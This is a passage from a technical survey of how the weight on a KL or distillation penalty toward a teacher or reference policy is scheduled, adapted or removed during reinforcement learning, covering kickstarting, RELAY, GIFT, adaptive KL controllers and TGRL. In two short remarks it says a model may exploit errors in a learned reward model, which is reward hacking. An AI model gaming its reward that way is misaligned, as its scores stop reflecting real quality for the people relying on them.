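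Lowering the weight to zero wasn't enough. The learners whose weight started at 2 and fell over 2 billion or 4 billion frames ended at 51.5 and 50.3, no better than the 51.9 of the network that learned alone. A weight that started at 1 and fell over 4 billion frames gave 53.1, which is only slightly better. These learners had 6 to 8 billion frames left after the penalty disappeared, but surprisingly they didn't catch up with the learners on faster schedules. They may have picked up habits from the teacher that were slow to unlearn, but the experiments didn't test this. Schmitt and colleagues say only that the weight has to fall quickly and that this wasn't obvious beforehand.

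The final scores follow the total guidance closely. The two schedules with a total of 1 ended within 0.3 points of each other, although one started twice as strong and lasted half as long. The two with a total of 2 also scored close to each other, about 8 points lower. In these runs, a strong, short schedule worked about as well as a weak, long one with the same total, and the best total was somewhere around 1.

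The published scores have no error bars, which limits what we can conclude from this pattern. Each score averages the best three agents in a group trained together. Those agents copied network weights from one another during training, so they aren't independent repeats. The gap between 59.4 and 60.8 could easily be due to chance, but the 20-point gap between the best linear schedule and the constant weights is much less likely to be.

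After 1 billion frames, all eight schedules scored between 39.2 and 41.3, so comparing the runs then would not have revealed which would reach 60 and which would stay at 41.

### Letting a population choose the weight

Schmitt and colleagues also use population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel, to adjust the weight β. Occasionally, each agent is compared with another chosen at random. If the other is performing significantly better, the agent copies its network weights and settings, including β. Either way, each of the agent's settings then has a fixed chance of a small random change. Settings that improve performance spread through the population, so β can rise or fall during training without a preset schedule.

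The population's weight became almost negligible after about 2 billion frames, when the best hand-written schedule also reached zero. The final score of 56.9 is 5 points higher than the score from learning alone and higher than the scores of three of the six linear schedules, but 3.9 points below the best of them. Schmitt and colleagues consider the method an efficient alternative to trying many schedules. However, agents copy whichever agent is currently ahead, so the method can favor a weight that helps now over one that would help later.

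The teacher helped more early in training than a comparison of final scores would show. The kickstarted network reached a score of 30 in 0.13 billion frames, compared with 0.99 billion without a teacher, about a sevenfold speedup. By a score of 50, the speedup had fallen to about 1.5 times.

A learner with several teachers may outgrow them at different times, so a single schedule seems especially crude. In another experiment, each of the 30 tasks had its own specialist teacher. The population adjusted a separate weight for each teacher, along with a shared factor that scaled all the weights together. The learner scored 73.8, compared with 51.9 for the same network trained without teachers. Separate weights added almost nothing over one shared weight that changed during training, while a constant weight again did poorly.

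The separate weights did let the learner drop a useless teacher. In a laser-tag task with a single opponent, encounters were so rare that the specialist never learned to play, and the population quickly reduced that teacher's weight to zero. The learner still mastered the task, using skills from the specialist for a version with three opponents, where rewards were more frequent. Someone writing schedules by hand would have had to know beforehand that the first teacher was incompetent.

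### Ending guidance before training ends

*Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares four schedules for the penalty weight when training a language model on mathematics. The learner, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote its own answers and earned a reward for correct ones. At each position in an answer, a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, supplied its most probable next token. The penalty was the learner's negative log-probability of that token, which approximates forward KL. Training lasted 300 steps.

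| Schedule | Starting weight | Reaches zero | Total guidance (weight × steps) | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.002 | never | 0.6 | good at first, then flat |
| Strong start | 0.02 | step 200 | 2.0 | much lower early on |
| Decay to the last step | 0.002 | step 300 | 0.3 | fell behind late in training |
| Early end | 0.002 | step 200 | 0.2 | highest at the end |

Liu and colleagues published this comparison as curves of training reward and gave test scores for only two of the schedules. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the early-end schedule scored 45.6 and the constant weight 44.1, while a similar learner with no teacher scored 43.4. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, the averages were 56.8, 56.0 and 52.1, respectively. The constant weight did much less damage here than in kickstarting, possibly because the teacher, which scored 68.6 on the same mathematics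 benchmarks, stayed far ahead of the learner.

Their explanation is that the learner needs a period with no guidance to refine its policy using only the reward. This fits the calculation for forward KL, where any leftover weight makes the policy worse. But the early-end schedule also had the least total guidance of the four, which could explain the result instead. They didn't test a schedule that started at 0.00133 and reached zero at step 300, which would have had the same total guidance but no unguided period.

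Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, isolated the effect of a leftover weight more directly. They trained a small language model to answer medical questions and rewarded it according to a rubric (a list of written criteria). The teacher was a frozen copy of the original model that could read the rubric. After 200 steps with the teacher's weight held at 0.01, they continued training from the same saved model in several ways. By steps 360 to 390, the validation score had risen by 2.9 points with the weight kept at 0.01, 4.1 points with it cut to 0.003, and 5.1 points with the teacher removed. For about the first 60 steps after the split, cutting the weight had worked slightly better than removing the teacher.

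They also varied the date of removal. On a separate test with a different judge, the final scores were:

| Teacher removed | Score |
|---|---|
| Step 140 | 45.81 |
| Step 171 | 46.77 |
| Step 200 | 46.38 |
| Never | 44.17 |
| No teacher at any point | 42.15 |

Removing the teacher about 30 steps away from the best time lowered the score by at most 1 point, while never removing it lowered the score by 2.6 points. Zheng and colleagues trained each version only once, so the ranking of the three removal times could be due to chance.

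### Gradual or sudden removal

*RELAY* removes the teacher in a single step, and there is some evidence that this works at least as well as a gradual decline. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Beats Joint*, trained a small language model with a larger one as its teacher, using reverse KL. They compared a constant weight, a linear decline from 0.2 to 0.002, and a sudden switch at step 60 from pure distillation to pure reinforcement learning. The scores below are the percentages of problems solved on a single attempt:

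| Task | Constant | Linear decline | Sudden switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 53.7 | 86.3 | 92.6 |
| Zebra puzzles | 54.8 | 49.9 | 59.7 |
| Countdown | 79.9 | 70.6 | 89.6 |
| Average of the three logic puzzles | 62.8 | 68.9 | 80.6 |
| Average of four mathematics tests | 29.0 | 30.0 | 31.8 |

On average across the three logic puzzles, the linear decline did better than the constant weight, but only because of Knights and Knaves, in which the solver works out who is lying. It did worse than the constant weight on the other two. The sudden switch did best on all three.

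Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to interference between the two training signals when both are active. However, the three learners differed in more than the shape of their schedules. The learner with the sudden switch received no reward before it, whereas the other two received reward throughout. The linear schedule also ended slightly above zero. On mathematics, the sudden switch's lead was statistically clear against six of the nine competing methods in the study, but not against the three strongest.

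*GIFT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) objects to lowering the weight for a different reason, because this weakens useful and harmful guidance equally. Its method keeps the weight at 1 and instead reduces the share of tokens that receive guidance. It first drops tokens where the teacher's update would oppose the reward's update. Of the rest, it keeps longest those where the teacher's update moves the learner in a direction that the reward's update doesn't.

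With an 8-billion-parameter model, this approach averaged 78.96% on three mathematics competitions. Ordinary annealing, which lowers the weight on all tokens, averaged 76.09%, slightly below the 76.64% from reinforcement learning without a teacher.

They also varied when guidance ended. In a 96-step run, ending at step 50 gave 77.46%, step 78 gave 78.96% and step 90 gave 77.64%. Step 78's lead depends almost entirely on one competition, the 30-problem 2025 AIME, where the scores were 65.83%, 71.11% and 68.06%. The gap between the first two is about one and a half problems. On the other two competitions combined, ending at step 50 did slightly better than ending at step 78.

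### Decaying imitation terms in robotics

Demonstrations can also guide a learner directly, without a reference policy that assigns probabilities. Demonstration Augmented Policy Gradient (DAPG), a method for training robot hands, begins by cloning the demonstrations and then adds an imitation term to each reinforcement learning update. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) gives the update as

Σ ∇ ln π(a|s) · A(s, a) + Σ ∇ ln π(a|s) · w(s, a)

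The first sum runs over the learner's own actions. A(s, a) is the advantage, or how much better an action turned out than the learner's average in that situation. The second sum runs over the demonstrated actions and makes them more likely. Its weight w decays exponentially to zero.

This imitation term has the same effect as a forward-KL penalty toward the demonstrators, computed in situations they visited, whereas Kickstarting computes its penalty in situations the learner visits. Imitating demonstrations therefore provides no direct guidance in situations the demonstrators never encountered, but it also doesn't require a teacher that can respond to new situations.

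*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) introduced DAPG for a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 degrees of freedom. The method needed up to 30 times less experience than learning from scratch with a hand-designed reward and learned each task in under 5 hours. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the simulated learners eventually outperformed the demonstrations while keeping some of their style, and applies the method to physical robot hands. The 30-fold figure measures the combined effect of cloning, the imitation term and its decay, so it doesn't show how much the decay contributed.

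The same problem affects the Minecraft result in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. The researchers lowered the weight of the penalty for moving away from the cloned policy during training, but their comparison with no penalty didn't test whether a constant weight would have stopped the agent from improving later.

In *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues (2023) compared constant and decaying weights. In growing-batch learning, a fixed policy collects a large batch of data, the learner trains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats a few times. This falls between learning from a fixed dataset and learning continuously, and it suits areas such as healthcare, where people want to check each new policy before using it.

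They first cloned a policy from 1,000 episodes of a teacher's behavior on each of six simulated control tasks. They then minimized a mixture of two losses:

(1 − α) · reinforcement learning loss + α · (distance from the cloned action)²

Dividing by 1 − α gives an ordinary penalty with weight β = α/(1 − α). At α = 1 the learner only imitates, at α = 0.5 the two parts have equal weight, and at α = 0.1 the penalty weight is about 0.11. The policies here choose a single action instead of a distribution, so a squared distance replaces the KL divergence. For two normal distributions with the same variance σ², the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ².

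Without a penalty, performance fell sharply as soon as reinforcement learning began. The learner had a good policy but a poor value function (its estimate of the return from each action), and updates based on bad estimates undid the cloning. A constant α of 0.5 reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it, and too strong a penalty kept the learner from improving on its starting performance. When α started at 1 and decayed exponentially, the drop disappeared. With a fast enough decay and enough cycles of data collection, the learner also improved on its starting performance.

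In this setting, the schedule mainly gives the value function time to become accurate, which affects when the guidance should end. In a further experiment, the teacher suggested an action for each situation in the collected data, and the learner was penalized for differing from those suggestions. The learner reached expert level within four cycles under the slower of two decay rates, but its performance dropped severely under the faster one. Faster decay had helped with the other form of guidance on the same six tasks.

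Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues also tried having the learner imitate the teacher only where the learner's value function estimated that the teacher's action was at least as good as the learner's. This method needed no decay rate and eventually reached expert performance, although it learned more slowly at first than the scheduled version.

### Choosing the end point

The harm from ending guidance at the wrong time depends on why the learner needed it. In kickstarting, ending guidance after 1 billion frames instead of 2 billion lowered the score by 1.4 points, while waiting until 4 billion lowered it by 7.7. Those learners already had a reward signal they could learn from, so losing the teacher early did little harm. In growing-batch learning, ending guidance too early let an unreliable value function ruin a good policy. A learner that hasn't yet found any reward faces a similar risk if guidance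 ends too early.

The best time to end the guidance also varies between otherwise similar training runs. *RetireOPD* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to do household tasks in a text-based simulation and to shop on a simulated website. The gap between learner and teacher shrank early in training, then stopped shrinking somewhere between step 50 and step 90, depending on the model and the task. A schedule that ended at step 50 would suit some of these runs but would cut off others about halfway through the period when guidance was useful.

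Yu and colleagues remove the teacher once the gap has stopped shrinking and the learner's success rate has reached 90% of the teacher's, rather than at a preset time. *RELAY* uses a similar rule, which compares the average distillation loss over successive 20-step windows and removes the teacher when the improvement stays below 5% for five comparisons in a row. Zheng and colleagues chose these settings using one model and one subject, then reused them for three other combinations. The rule removed the teacher between steps 122 and 171. Such rules adapt to the run but still depend on chosen thresholds, and with some other settings *RELAY*'s rule never removed the teacher.

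A preset schedule makes no such correction. The kickstarting schedules gave similar results after 1 billion frames, so finding the best one required training all of them for much longer. The best schedule ended at 2 billion frames, but it was tested with only one small teacher, one larger learner and one set of tasks. A better teacher or a harder task could easily have changed the best end point.

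## Holding the divergence at a target

A preset schedule lowers β at the same rate however far the learner is from the reference. Another option is to choose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training. The controller measures the learner's divergence from the reference, then raises β if the divergence is above the target and lowers β if it is below.

Ziegler and colleagues built such a controller for their GPT-2 experiments because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the original model, which made the runs hard to compare. In their test with a known reward, models that diverged further from the original earned more reward but wrote less natural text, so a run with a high reward might only have diverged further.

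### The proportional controller

At each update, the controller computes a relative error, clips it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by a number close to one:

e = clip((D − D_target) / D_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the target is 8 nats, as in some of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, and the measured divergence D is 12 nats. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays this high, β doubles in about 35 updates, since ln 2/ln 1.02 ≈ 35. The steps get smaller near the target. At a divergence of 8.4 nats, the error is 0.05 and β rises by only 0.5%.

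β stops changing only when the divergence equals the target, so the designer doesn't need to know the scale of the rewards. If someone multiplied all the rewards by ten, the controller would eventually multiply β by ten as well, which would take at least 116 updates.

The designer needs to know whether the divergence is measured per token or over a whole continuation. Ziegler and colleagues' continuations were 24 tokens long, so 8 nats per continuation is about 0.33 nats per token. *Pixelis*, described below, sets its target at 0.15 per token.

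This controller changes β in the opposite order from an annealing schedule. The learner usually starts as a copy of the reference, with a divergence of zero, so β falls by 2% per update until the learner gets close to the target. If that takes 200 updates, β drops to less than 2% of its starting value. If the learner then overshoots the target, restoring the original β takes about 200 more updates. The guidance is therefore weakest when the learner first moves away from the reference, which poorly suits a learner that needs most of its help early.

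Later versions mostly change how quickly β responds. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses 0.2 instead of 0.1 in the second formula, which cuts β's doubling time to about 18 updates. The software library PyTorch includes a ready-made version, *AdaptiveKLController*, with a setting for the speed of adjustment.

*Pixelis* (2026), a method for training models to reason about images, adds two terms to the formula. One grows with the sum of past errors, so the correction gets stronger if the divergence stays off target. The other responds to how fast the error is changing, to reduce overshoot. The aim is to hold the divergence between 0.10 and 0.20 per token. According to *Pixelis*, this controller settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional one when the data change.

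*Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) combines a slow adjustment based on smoothed divergence with a fast one that raises β on batches with uncertain preferences. Chai reports consistent improvements over fixed and scheduled values. However, β has a different role in this method. Chai describes a high β as amplifying updates and increasing drift from the reference.

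### A run in which the penalty took over

An adaptive weight can also destabilize training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained a 125-million-parameter language model to give helpful and harmless answers, using PPO with Ziegler and colleagues' controller. The reward began to fall partway through the run, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the model having moved so far from the original that the KL term outweighed the reward. Without the controller, the model reached a higher reward but also a much higher divergence.

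The controller's slow response could produce this pattern. While the divergence is below the target, β shrinks, so the learner can move away from the reference quickly. β then rises while the divergence is above the target, and the learner has to give up reward to come back. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the comparison used only one random seed. They also saw some instability in PPO without the controller, and less instability in larger models, so the controller probably wasn't the only cause.

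The reward came from a trained reward model, so a falling score doesn't necessarily mean the answers got worse. If the model had been exploiting errors in the reward model, moving back toward the original model could have improved the answers.

### Targets for a single update

Schulman and colleagues used an older, cruder controller in the KL-penalty version of PPO. It doubles β if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, halves it if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With a target of 8, a divergence just above 12 would double β immediately, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' controller would need about 35 updates. Schulman and colleagues found that the divergence was rarely far from the target and that the starting value of β hardly mattered, because the rule corrected it quickly. The penalty still performed worse than clipping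 in their experiments. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) uses the same rule with a target of 0.02 and keeps β between 0.01 and 5.

PPO's target differs from Ziegler and colleagues' controller mainly in that it limits the learner's divergence from its previous version, as a trust region does. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved. Ten equal steps in the same direction, each with a divergence of 0.02 nats, therefore take the learner roughly 10² × 0.02 = 2 nats from where it began.

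*LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same square law to choose the size of each update before applying it. It estimates the divergence q that a proposed update would cause, then multiplies the update by √(δ/q), up to a maximum, where δ is the divergence budget. If an update would cause four times the allowed divergence, the method halves it.

They compared several budgets by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with two random seeds for each setting. The table shows averages over steps 700 to 800:

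| Budget for each update | Problems solved on a single attempt | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| No budget, fixed relative update size | 70.30% | 774 |
| Constant 0.0015 | 63.43% | 976 |
| Constant 0.00015 | 71.03% | 858 |
| Annealed from 0.0002 toward 0.00002 | 71.47% | 832 |

The large constant budget clearly did worst, but the other three results are too close to rank with two seeds. Zhang and colleagues note that training without a budget was also stable, and that the annealed runs, which they collected separately, started from a different budget than either constant setting.

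The comparison also stopped before much annealing had happened. The annealed budget followed a cosine curve over 1,500 steps, so it would still have been about 0.0001 at step 800, not far below the small constant budget of 0.00015. Annealing here tightens the limit over time, which may help stabilize training but has no bearing on whether a learner should gradually gain more freedom from a fixed reference.

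### From a target to a constraint

The idea of a target can also be written as a constrained problem, where ε is the largest divergence allowed:

maximize E[r] subject to D(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε

The standard way to solve it is to give the constraint a weight β ≥ 0, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and define

L(π, β) = E[r] + β · (ε − D(π ‖ π_ref)).

For any policy within the budget, the added term is zero or positive, so L is at least as large as the policy's reward. The maximum of L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the reward available within the budget. For a given β, βε is a constant, so maximizing L is the same as maximizing the penalized objective. The maximizer is π_opt, and the bound is

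g(β) = β · (ε + ln Z).

The best bound is the lowest value of g. When ε is positive, this lowest value equals the best reward available within the budget, because the expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, the divergence is convex, and the reference itself is strictly inside the budget. To find the minimum, we need the slope of g. A small change in β also changes π_opt, but this has no first-order effect on L because π_opt already maximizes it. That leaves

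g′(β) = ε − D(π_opt ‖ π_ref).

Taking a gradient step downhill, with step size η, and not letting β go below zero gives the update

β_new = max(0, β + η · (D − ε)).

Like Ziegler and colleagues' controller, this update raises β when the divergence is too high and lowers it when the divergence is too low. It adds a correction to β instead of multiplying β by a factor, so β can reach exactly zero. Training settles either with β positive and the divergence equal to the budget, or with β at zero and the learner staying within the budget without a penalty.

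### A KL budget for robot policies

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this update to improve policies for simulated robots. The reference policy is cloned from recorded behavior and generates each action by adjusting random noise over ten steps. The paper measures the divergence over this whole sequence of adjustments. This is never smaller than the divergence between the final actions, so a budget on it limits both. Dong and colleagues call the limit a trust region, but it restricts the distance from a fixed reference.

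They adapt β because the learner's value function contains errors, which a small β can greatly amplify. If every estimate is within δ of the true value, the errors can shift at most ½ · (exp(2δ/β) − 1) of the learner's probability to the wrong actions. For δ = 0.05, this bound is about 5% at β = 1 and 86% at β = 0.1. A large β protects the learner from a bad value function but prevents it from making much use of a good one.

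Dong and colleagues tested the method on 50 simulated tasks, including walking through mazes, moving cubes and solving puzzles. After cloning, they trained each learner for a million steps on fixed data. The method's average success rate was 68%, compared with 46% for the strongest alternative and 35% for a closely related method with a constant weight. On a separate can-handling task, two constant-weight methods fell from over 80% success to near zero, while the adaptive method remained stable.

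The same update can also adjust the weight of an ordinary KL penalty. In experiments on two tasks, this did much better than a constant weight. On two others, with a budget of 0.1, the divergence drifted well above the budget and the success rate fell. The main method, which builds β into how the learner generates actions, stayed close to the budget on the same tasks. With an ordinary penalty, a strong signal from the value function can overpower the controller, so setting a target doesn't guarantee that the learner stays near it.

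### Why a fixed target keeps the learner tied to the reference

Even when a controller works perfectly, a fixed target doesn't gradually free the learner. Take the two-action example again, where action A earns 0.6, action B earns 1.0, and the reference picks A 99% of the time. The target determines how often the learner picks B:

| Target divergence | β after settling | Probability of B | Reward lost |
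|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.120 | 22% | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 36% | 0.257 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 58% | 0.168 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 93% | 0.030 |
| 4.61 or more | approaches 0 | approaches 100% | approaches 0 |

With a target of 1, β settles at about 0.1 and the learner picks B 36% of the time, no matter how long training lasts. The controller adapts β only to keep the learner's divergence from the reference policy at the target.

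A larger reward for B wouldn't change this. Suppose B earned 40 more than A instead of 0.4 more. With β fixed at 0.1, the learner would pick B almost every time. A controller with a target of 1 would raise β to about 10, and the learner would still pick B 36% of the time. Holding the divergence at a target is useful when a very high reward probably reflects a flaw in the reward model, but harmful when B really is that much better.

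Even if B earned only 0.001 more than A, the controller would lower β to about 0.00025, and the learner would again pick B 36% of the time. A controller that aims for an exact divergence therefore raises the divergence when it is below the target, as well as lowering it when it is above. To raise it, the controller weakens the penalty until even a trivial difference in reward, which could just be an error in the reward model, moves the learner to the target.

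An inequality constraint, which only sets an upper limit, avoids this less often than one might expect. The learner also uses its whole budget if that earns more reward, so β reaches zero only if the best policy without a penalty is within the budget. For example, if the reference were right about A, the best policy would always pick A. Its divergence would be only 0.01, so a budget of 1 would not restrict it.

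In that case, Ziegler and colleagues' controller would behave almost identically. It would keep lowering β toward zero, but β would stay positive, so the penalty would never reward the learner for moving away from the reference. An equality controller would force the learner away from a good reference only if it allowed β to become negative.

A minimum value for β can also keep some penalty in place. Dong and colleagues restrict β to between 0.01 and 100, and *Pixelis* sets a minimum of 0.001.

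### Choosing the target

A fixed target stops restricting the learner only if it is at least as large as the best policy's divergence from the reference. That divergence is ln 100, or about 4.61 nats, in the two-action example and 10.5 nats in the earlier example of a 100-step sequence. Calculating it requires knowing the best policy, which training is supposed to find.

If the target applies to the average divergence over many situations, the learner can copy the reference in most of them and use nearly all the allowed divergence in the few where a different action earns much more. But the target still has to be large enough to allow those departures.

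*TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the choice of target matters. It tested COSIL (Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), which adjusts the penalty weight to keep the learner at a fixed distance from a teacher. The distance is a cross-entropy averaged over the learner's own actions, which equals the reverse KL plus the learner's entropy.

The four tasks were difficult because the teacher had information that the learner lacked. In one, a goal and a trap in a maze switched places at random between episodes. The teacher could see which was the goal and went straight to it. The learner could find out only by first going to a button, which the teacher never did. A learner that only imitated the teacher reached the goal half the time, and to do better it had to depart from the teacher and visit the button.

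Shenfeld and colleagues tried eight target distances on each task, with five random seeds. With the best target for each task, COSIL matched their own method, which adjusts the weight according to whether the teacher improves performance, approximately on three of the four tasks. Averaged over all eight targets, COSIL performed significantly worse. Their own method used the same settings on every task. They wrote their own implementation of COSIL, so this isn't an independent test.

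The average over eight targets depends partly on the choice of targets, so it doesn't measure what an experienced designer would achieve. But it does show that designers can't leave the target at a default value. Shenfeld and colleagues explain that nobody knows in advance how similar the learner and teacher should be, and that the right distance can change drastically between tasks because it depends on the available actions.

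Dong and colleagues also had to choose a budget for each group of tasks, from eight values between 0.5 and 4. They chose 0.5 for five of the ten groups, including moving two or three cubes and walking a simulated humanoid through a maze. For the larger of two puzzles, success kept rising with the budget up to 4, the highest value they tried. They chose 4, but a larger budget might have worked better.

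### Raising the target during training

Dong and colleagues had to change the budget during training for one task, the largest maze. A budget of 0.5 gave the most stable training on fixed data, but it slowed improvement once the learner began collecting its own experience, so they raised it to 3.0 for the rest of training. They attribute the need for a larger budget to the amount of exploration that such a large maze requires.

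The change also fits their concern about errors in the value function. While the data are fixed, the learner can't try an unfamiliar action to check its estimated value, so a tight budget is safer. Once the learner can act for itself, it can correct its mistakes, so a looser budget is less risky.

The value of β can help a designer decide when to raise the target. At the constrained optimum, β equals the extra reward the learner would gain per nat added to the target. With a target of 1 in the two-action example, β is about 0.1, so raising the target by 0.1 would gain about 0.01 in reward. If β stays well above zero late in training, the learner could probably gain more reward with a higher target. However, this applies only to the reward used in training, so β will also be high if a flawed reward model gives high scores to bad answers.

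The learner can depart from the reference permanently only if the target grows until it no longer restricts the best policy, or if the reference moves. In the two-action example, a learner with a target of 1 picks B 36% of the time. If the designer then made that learner the new reference and kept the target at 1, the next learner could pick B more than 99% of the time.

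## Weights that depend on whether the reference helps

A target divergence limits how far the learner moves from the reference, whether or not moving earns more reward. Another approach is to test whether the reference is helping and set the penalty weight accordingly. Some tests produce one weight for the whole policy, while others produce a separate weight for each situation, sampled answer or action.

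### Comparing guided and unguided learners

Shenfeld and colleagues propose Teacher Guided Reinforcement Learning (TGRL), which trains two learners at once. The guided learner maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from a teacher, while the unguided learner maximizes reward alone. The penalty's weight rises when the guided learner earns more reward and falls when the unguided learner does.

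This rule comes from a constrained problem. Let R(π) be a policy's expected return and C(π) its discounted cross-entropy to the teacher, averaged over the learner's own actions. The guided learner has to do at least as well as the unguided one:

maximize R(π) − β₀ · C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ R(π_alone)

Giving the constraint a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and collecting the terms in R(π) gives

R(π) − β₀ · C(π) + λ · [R(π) − R(π_alone)] = (1 + λ) · [R(π) − β₀/(1 + λ) · C(π)] − λ · R(π_alone).

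The last term doesn't depend on the guided learner, and the factor 1 + λ doesn't change which policy is best. The guided learner therefore trains with an effective penalty weight of

β = β₀/(1 + λ).

The weight is at its maximum, β₀, when λ is zero, and it approaches zero as λ grows. (The paper writes α for β₀.) The slope of the expression with respect to λ is R(π) − R(π_alone), so a downhill step of size μ is

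λ_new = max(0, λ − μ · [R(π) − R(π_alone)]).

The paper's pseudocode has a plus sign where this formula has a minus. The plus sign would raise the teacher's weight when the teacher was doing harm.

In the two-action example, A earns 0.6, B earns 1.0 and the reference picks A 99% of the time. With a cross-entropy penalty, A is worth 0.6 + β · ln 0.99 and B is worth 1.0 + β · ln 0.01. Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty doesn't reward randomness, so the best policy always takes the action with the higher total, which is A when β is above 0.087 and B when β is below 0.087.

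Shenfeld and colleagues start with β₀ = 3 and λ = 9, so β = 0.3 and the guided learner picks A. If the unguided learner discovers B, it earns 0.4 more than the guided learner, and λ rises. Once λ passes about 33, β drops below 0.087 and the guided learner switches to B. Both learners then earn 1.0, so λ stops changing and β stays just below 0.087, where it does no harm.

If the unguided learner also settles on A, both learners earn 0.6 and the teacher's weight never changes. The comparison lowers that weight only after the unguided learner has found something better.

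Measuring both returns accurately would take many episodes, so TGRL collects half its episodes with each learner, stores them all together, and estimates the difference in return from the learners' value functions. It also normalizes the difference so that one step size works across tasks. Storing the episodes together lets the unguided learner train on the guided learner's successes, which makes it a stronger baseline for comparison. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot, keeping the two sets of episodes separate gave worse results.

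### Teachers that see more than the learner

In most of TGRL's experiments, the teacher has information that the learner lacks. One experiment uses Tiger Door, the maze from the previous section, where the learner has to visit a button to find out which of two cells is the goal. The cells lie on either side of a fork in the corridor, and the turn to the button comes before the fork.

Imitation can't solve this maze, however good the teacher is. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that the best imitator averages the teacher's actions over all the situations that look the same to it:

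π_imitator(a | o) = E[π_teacher(a | s) | o]

Here, s is the full situation, and o is the part the learner observes. At the fork, the teacher turns left in half the episodes and right in the other half, so the imitator turns each way half the time.

TGRL solved Tiger Door and three other tasks of this kind. A harder task was to rotate a pen to a chosen orientation with a simulated robot hand. The teacher knew the pen's position and velocity. The learner had only touch sensors and the positions of its own joints, so it had to feel along the pen to work out how it was lying. Averaged over 1,000 random starting and goal positions, the success rates were:

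| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reward alone | 47% |
| Imitation alone | 54% |
| TGRL | 73% |
| Teacher | 78% |

In TGRL, the teacher's weight started high and fell during training. TGRL performed better by the end of training than versions of the same method with a constant weight, so adjusting the weight improved performance as well as avoiding a search for the best constant.

Shenfeld and colleagues also made some teachers deliberately worse. The next table gives the learner's final success rate, averaged over 10 random seeds:

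| Teacher's success rate | Learner in Tiger Door | Learner in Lava Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 97% |
| 40% | 100% | 65% |

In Lava Crossing, the learner has to cross a maze of lava while seeing only a small patch in front of it. A learner trained on reward alone never succeeds, so the unguided learner depends on the guided learner's episodes. With a poor teacher, those episodes contain fewer successes to learn from, which probably explains why the result with the 40% teacher was better than the teacher but far from perfect.

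Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint does not help if the unguided learner fails completely. Imitation can also be a local optimum, where every small change makes the learner worse. If the learner must move far from the teacher to improve, the policies in between may earn less reward than the teacher, and the learner may need a separate incentive to explore.

### Comparing the learner's score with the teacher's

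A cheaper test for the whole policy compares the learner with the teacher, so it needs no second learner. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, first train a teacher on the task and record its average score late in training. They then set the learner's distillation weight to

β = max(1 − learner's recent score / teacher's score, 0).

A learner with half the teacher's score gets a weight of 0.5. Once it matches the teacher, the method removes the teacher permanently.

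This rule is based on a small experiment with one 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and several saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter learner. Each version was trained for 15 steps with distillation and 15 steps without it. Distillation helped the weakest versions most and harmed those that were better than the teacher.

In the main experiments, language models did household tasks, shopped on a simulated website and carried out simulated science experiments. The average success rates were:

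| Training | 7B learner, 1.5B teacher | 14B learner, 1.5B teacher | 7B learner, 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher itself | 40.9% | 40.9% | 50.8% |
| Reward only | 53.0% | 61.9% | 53.0% |
| Constant weight | 39.1% | 40.9% | 51.2% |
| Preset decline | 49.7% | 47.7% | 61.2% |
| Weight based on the gap | 64.8% | 66.3% | 64.7% |

With a constant weight, the learner finished within 2 points of its teacher every time, as in kickstarting. The preset schedule for lowering the weight came from *ATOD*. It worked well with the better teacher, but with the weaker one the learner did worse than it did without a teacher.

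The science results should be interpreted with some caution. Before training, the 7B learner succeeded in 10.9% of the standard test episodes, against 12.8% for the smaller teacher. If the training scores were similar, the weight would have started near 0.14 and soon reached zero. Yet the guided learner finished at 48.4%, compared with 38.0% for the learner trained on reward alone. Either brief, weak guidance early in training matters a great deal, or separate training runs differ by several points. Huang and colleagues evaluated each final model three times, which doesn't measure how much separate training runs differ.

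A learner can also score below its teacher without benefiting from the teacher's guidance. In Tiger Door, a pure imitator succeeds half as often as a perfect teacher, so this rule would keep the weight at 0.5 for as long as the learner kept imitating. TGRL compares the learner with an unguided one, which can reveal that imitating the teacher is holding the learner back, because the unguided learner may find the button.

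### Situations where the learner can't copy the teacher

A single weight is crude when the teacher gives good guidance in some situations and useless guidance in others. ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues introduced, sets a weight for each situation according to how well a learner could copy the teacher there. An auxiliary policy trains only by imitation, using what the learner can see. The weight on imitation in situation s is

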